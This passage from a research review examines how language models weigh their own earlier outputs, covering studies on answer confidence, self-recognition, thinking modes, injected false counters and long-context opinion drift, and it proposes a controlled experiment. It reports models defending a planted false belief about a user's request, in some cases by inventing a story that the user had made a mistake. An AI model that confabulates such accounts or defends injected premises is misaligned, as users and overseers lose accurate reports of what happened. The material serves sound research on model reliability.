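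Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of authorship in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. A second prompt asked for a final answer and either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". In some conditions the prompt also included an invented opinion attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it could not.

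Confidence was measured from the probabilities the model gave to the two options. With the first answer hidden and no advice, average confidence in the original choice did not change, as expected without new information. With the answer visible, it ended up 21 percentage points too high. When the first answer was hidden and the adviser agreed with it, confidence rose by about 17 points. Seeing its own answer thus raised the model's confidence about as much as agreement from an adviser with an average accuracy of 75%, although the answer contained no new information.

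Simple copying does not explain this. In an easier task, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's correct answer with a wrong one, and the model changed it 74.5% of the time. It changed its own correct answers only 8.8% of the time, so its final answer still depended on the question. Copying could matter more on hard questions, where the model has weaker grounds for preferring a different answer to the visible one.

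In the most relevant variation, the model was told that the visible answer came from a different language model of similar size, and the effect disappeared. The model changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. An effect caused by a general tendency to repeat whatever is in the history, or by harm from a longer history, would not depend on this label.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model has a drive for self-consistency, and that a visible answer stands in for the evidence that produced it. The second suggestion is close to self-delusion. Their experiment cannot separate the two, because the other source was only as well informed as the model. If anything, the result is the reverse of correct Bayesian updating, since a separate model's answer would have been some evidence, while the model's own was none.

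A model can discount its own words only if it can distinguish them from text from other sources. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 25 open models, including recent ones such as Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash. The researchers placed identical text in a message marked as the assistant's, the user's or the system's. In 13 models, the internal activity for the assistant's version was distinct from the activity for the other two. Only seven of these 13 could also reliably identify which messages were their own.

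Editing a few directions in the internal activity of several models made them stop claiming their own messages or start claiming a user's. The same edits changed how some of them played a guessing game in which the right move depended on who had written an earlier message. But models' ability to recognize their own messages can depend on superficial cues. In Qwen3.8-27B with thinking turned off, removing an empty formatting block from the earlier message cut the probability of a correct claim from 0.79 to 0.10.

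The study did not test whether models give more weight to their own statements than to other people's. But the 12 models without the internal mark seem ill-equipped to treat their own words differently, as Ortega and colleagues advise. The other 13 have the mark, but could use it either to discount their own words or to defend them.

### Why thinking helps

Sinha and colleagues found one clear exception to self-conditioning. When Qwen3 models could think before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable regardless of how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for success instead of the most likely continuation. Or each turn may be more independent because the thinking from earlier turns is no longer in the history. In support of the second explanation, they observed that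 the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

Other results count against reinforcement learning as a complete explanation. Qwen3 models can run with thinking on or off using the same weights. Tsui found that when Qwen3-14B's own reply contained an error, the model reached the right answer 84% of the time with thinking and 12% without. The training is the same in both cases, so the benefit depends on the mode. Models fine-tuned on another model's reasoning also had much smaller blind spots, so the correcting behaviour can come from imitation.

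Writing out steps is also not enough to keep earlier errors from lowering accuracy. Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma 3 models histories with constructed step-by-step working, some of it wrong, and accuracy still fell as errors increased. These models could see all the earlier working, unlike the Qwen3 thinking models. Leaving Qwen3's old thinking in its history would help to separate the two explanations.

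The observation that thinking models ignore their earlier answers also raises a question about the scoring. A model that ignores a wrong total and adds up all the numbers again gets the true total, but the stated definition of turn accuracy counts this as an incorrect update of the wrong total. Either the models used the earlier totals without mentioning them, or the scoring of artificial histories did not follow the definition. If the scoring compared answers with the true total, part of the decline in models without thinking would come from building on a false number, which is closer to self-delusion.

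In either case, immunity in this task would not show that a model has learned to treat its actions as interventions, because all the numbers are in the prompt and the model can recompute the total. It cannot do the same for a date that it has guessed and cannot look up. In Kumaran and colleagues' test, o1-preview, which does reason before answering, was also more likely to keep its first answer when that answer was visible.

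Sinha and colleagues tried two simpler fixes. First, they told the model to check its previous total on every turn and recalculate if necessary. This helped Gemma 3 early on, but the extra text soon filled the space available for the history. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing, partly because they made mistakes in the checks. Second, they kept only the most recent turns. Gemma 3 12B did better with shorter histories, but trimming shortens the history and removes errors at the same time, so this test does not show which change helped. Trimming also works only when the latest turns contain everything the model needs.

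Many ordinary conversations seem to meet that condition. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that replacing a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the last exchange, often preserved the quality of its answers while using about an eighth of the text. In those conversations, 36.4% of the users' messages made sense without any history. Models with their own earlier replies in context sometimes carried errors and stylistic habits from one turn to the next.

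### Wrong counters, shifting opinions and planted beliefs

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, found a case where a model does accept a false value from its own history. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger one record at a time. It numbered each record, added two figures and reported whether the record was a duplicate. When its output was not altered, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then replaced one record number in the model's past output with a number ten higher. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the false number 16 to 20 steps later.

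When a reminder of the correct number preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right count, usually after one step. A single reminder was less reliable in a related experiment, where irrelevant text before each message disrupted the count in 15 of 20 runs. One reminder after the first error restored the correct count for at least five steps in eight of those 15 runs, but four of the eight later went wrong again.

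This doesn't establish that the model trusts its own record, because the task required it to continue from its last number. Serval points out that a model would behave the same way whether it treated the number as authoritative, followed a rule of adding one, or continued a pattern. The experiment also didn't test a false number that came from someone else.

Two other findings bear on the rival explanations. First, the irrelevant text left most lines with a wrong number, but the model's addition did not become noticeably worse. If the model had inferred that the author was generally careless, it might have made more errors in the sums too. However, the data can't exclude a moderate increase in those errors, and a line that correctly continues a wrong count may not look careless. Second, the model got worse at spotting duplicates late in the task, even in runs that had been free of errors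 until then. Long histories can therefore worsen performance without self-conditioning, although this analysis included only five late errors on each of two computers.

Models' opinions also shift as their context grows. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after debates, reading and online research. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate on moral and safety questions. Grok 4 changed its position on political questions in 27.2% of cases after reading long texts.

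A debate transcript contains an opponent's arguments as well as the model's own, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the model's own words. In the research condition, the model chose its sources and wrote notes and a report, which put more of its own text into the history than plain reading did. All six models changed their stated views less after research than after reading (1.7% versus 13.5% for GPT-5). This is only weak evidence that other people's text was the main influence, because the material also differed between the two conditions.

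Ou (2026) planted beliefs in another way in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*. A prompt asked for a haiku on one topic, such as a cellphone, while Ou altered the model's internal activity to represent another, such as a quark. When six reasoning models then had to quote the request, they named the planted topic in 47 of 48 model-topic combinations. In the four models whose poems Ou could score reliably, 99% of the haikus were about the planted topic.

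Warnings hardly helped. Even when the prompt repeated the true topic, fewer than 5% of the answers were about that topic alone. In 29% of the warned cases that Ou examined for one model, the model's reasoning included an invented story about the user, often that the user had made a mistake and corrected it.

This is indirect evidence at best, because the false belief came from an edit to the network and not from the model's own output. The experiment does show that reasoning before answering does not always protect a model from a false premise, since here the model reasoned from the premise and defended it.

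Serval, Ou, and Sinha and colleagues all tested models from 2025 or earlier, and their results may not hold for the frontier models of late 2026. The relevant properties can change between versions. Li and colleagues found the internal mark for a model's own messages in Qwen3.8-27B but not in Qwen3.5-27B or Qwen3.6-27B, which have the same architecture. They suspect that reinforcement learning in agent tasks creates the mark, but have not compared models before and after such training.

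### Separating the explanations

At least five hypotheses could explain why a model's earlier output affects its later output. They predict different results when an experimenter changes the history in particular ways.

| Explanation | Correct history of the same length | Same words credited to an equal | Records whose authors only guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference about a hidden fact | Little harm | Depends on how informed the source seems | Effect disappears |
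| Inference about the author's character | Little harm | Effect should weaken | Depends on what guessing implies about the author |
| Copying | Little harm | Effect remains | Effect remains |
| Decline in long histories | Harm remains | Harm remains | Harm remains |
| Training to stay consistent | Little harm | Effect disappears | Effect remains |

Sinha and colleagues' tests with correct histories showed that length explains only part of the loss of accuracy. The effect of changing the label in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment is evidence against copying and length as the reasons models stick to their answers. Neither experiment varied how much the writers of the training record knew, as the last column does. Varying this would distinguish self-delusion from training to stay consistent.

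### An experiment to isolate self-delusion

A suitable experiment could use invented bridges and decide by coin toss whether each one opened in 1931 or 1934, so that no model could know the answer. Researchers would train a small model on two kinds of record written in recognisably different styles. "Archive" entries would come from writers who looked up the date and got it right 95% of the time, and "notebook" entries from writers who guessed. A later line in each record would give the true date, so that the model could learn how reliable each style is.

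The model would then write an entry in one of the styles. The researchers would keep equal numbers of entries with each date and ask an indirect question, such as whether the bridge was open in 1932, which a model could not answer merely by repeating the date. In a comparison condition, they would put the same sentence in the same position but mark it as another author's. The table gives the probability of 1931 after an entry with that date.

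| Author and style of the entry | Correct | Self-delusion | Training to stay consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, archive | 50% | 95% | High |
| Model, notebook | 50% | 50% | High |
| Informed author, archive | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Guessing author, notebook | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first two rows are the decisive test. A self-deluded model would believe its guess in the archive style but not in the notebook style, because only the archive authors knew the date. A model that merely defends what it has said would treat both styles the same. A second test would be to show the model a web page that gives 1934, as in the original bridge example, after it has written an archive entry that gives 1931. A self-deluded model would put too little weight on the page.

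Researchers could run the same comparison on an existing language model by varying only whether a marker attributes the guess to the model or to an informed source. The results would be harder to interpret, because researchers know less about who wrote the training text and what those writers knew. The experiment could also borrow a step from *Contextual Drag* (2026), which prompts a model to judge a draft solution before solving the problem itself. Recording that judgement separately would help show whether an error changes the model's assessment or only the text it writes next.

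The researchers could also test the proposed cure directly on the small model by continuing its training on its own archive entries, each followed by the true date, mixed with an equal number of entries by informed authors. If the model uses the markers, the probability it assigns to a date it guessed should fall from 95% to 50%, while the probability it assigns to an informed author's date should stay at 95%. If it cannot tell the two kinds of entry apart, both probabilities should settle at about 73%.
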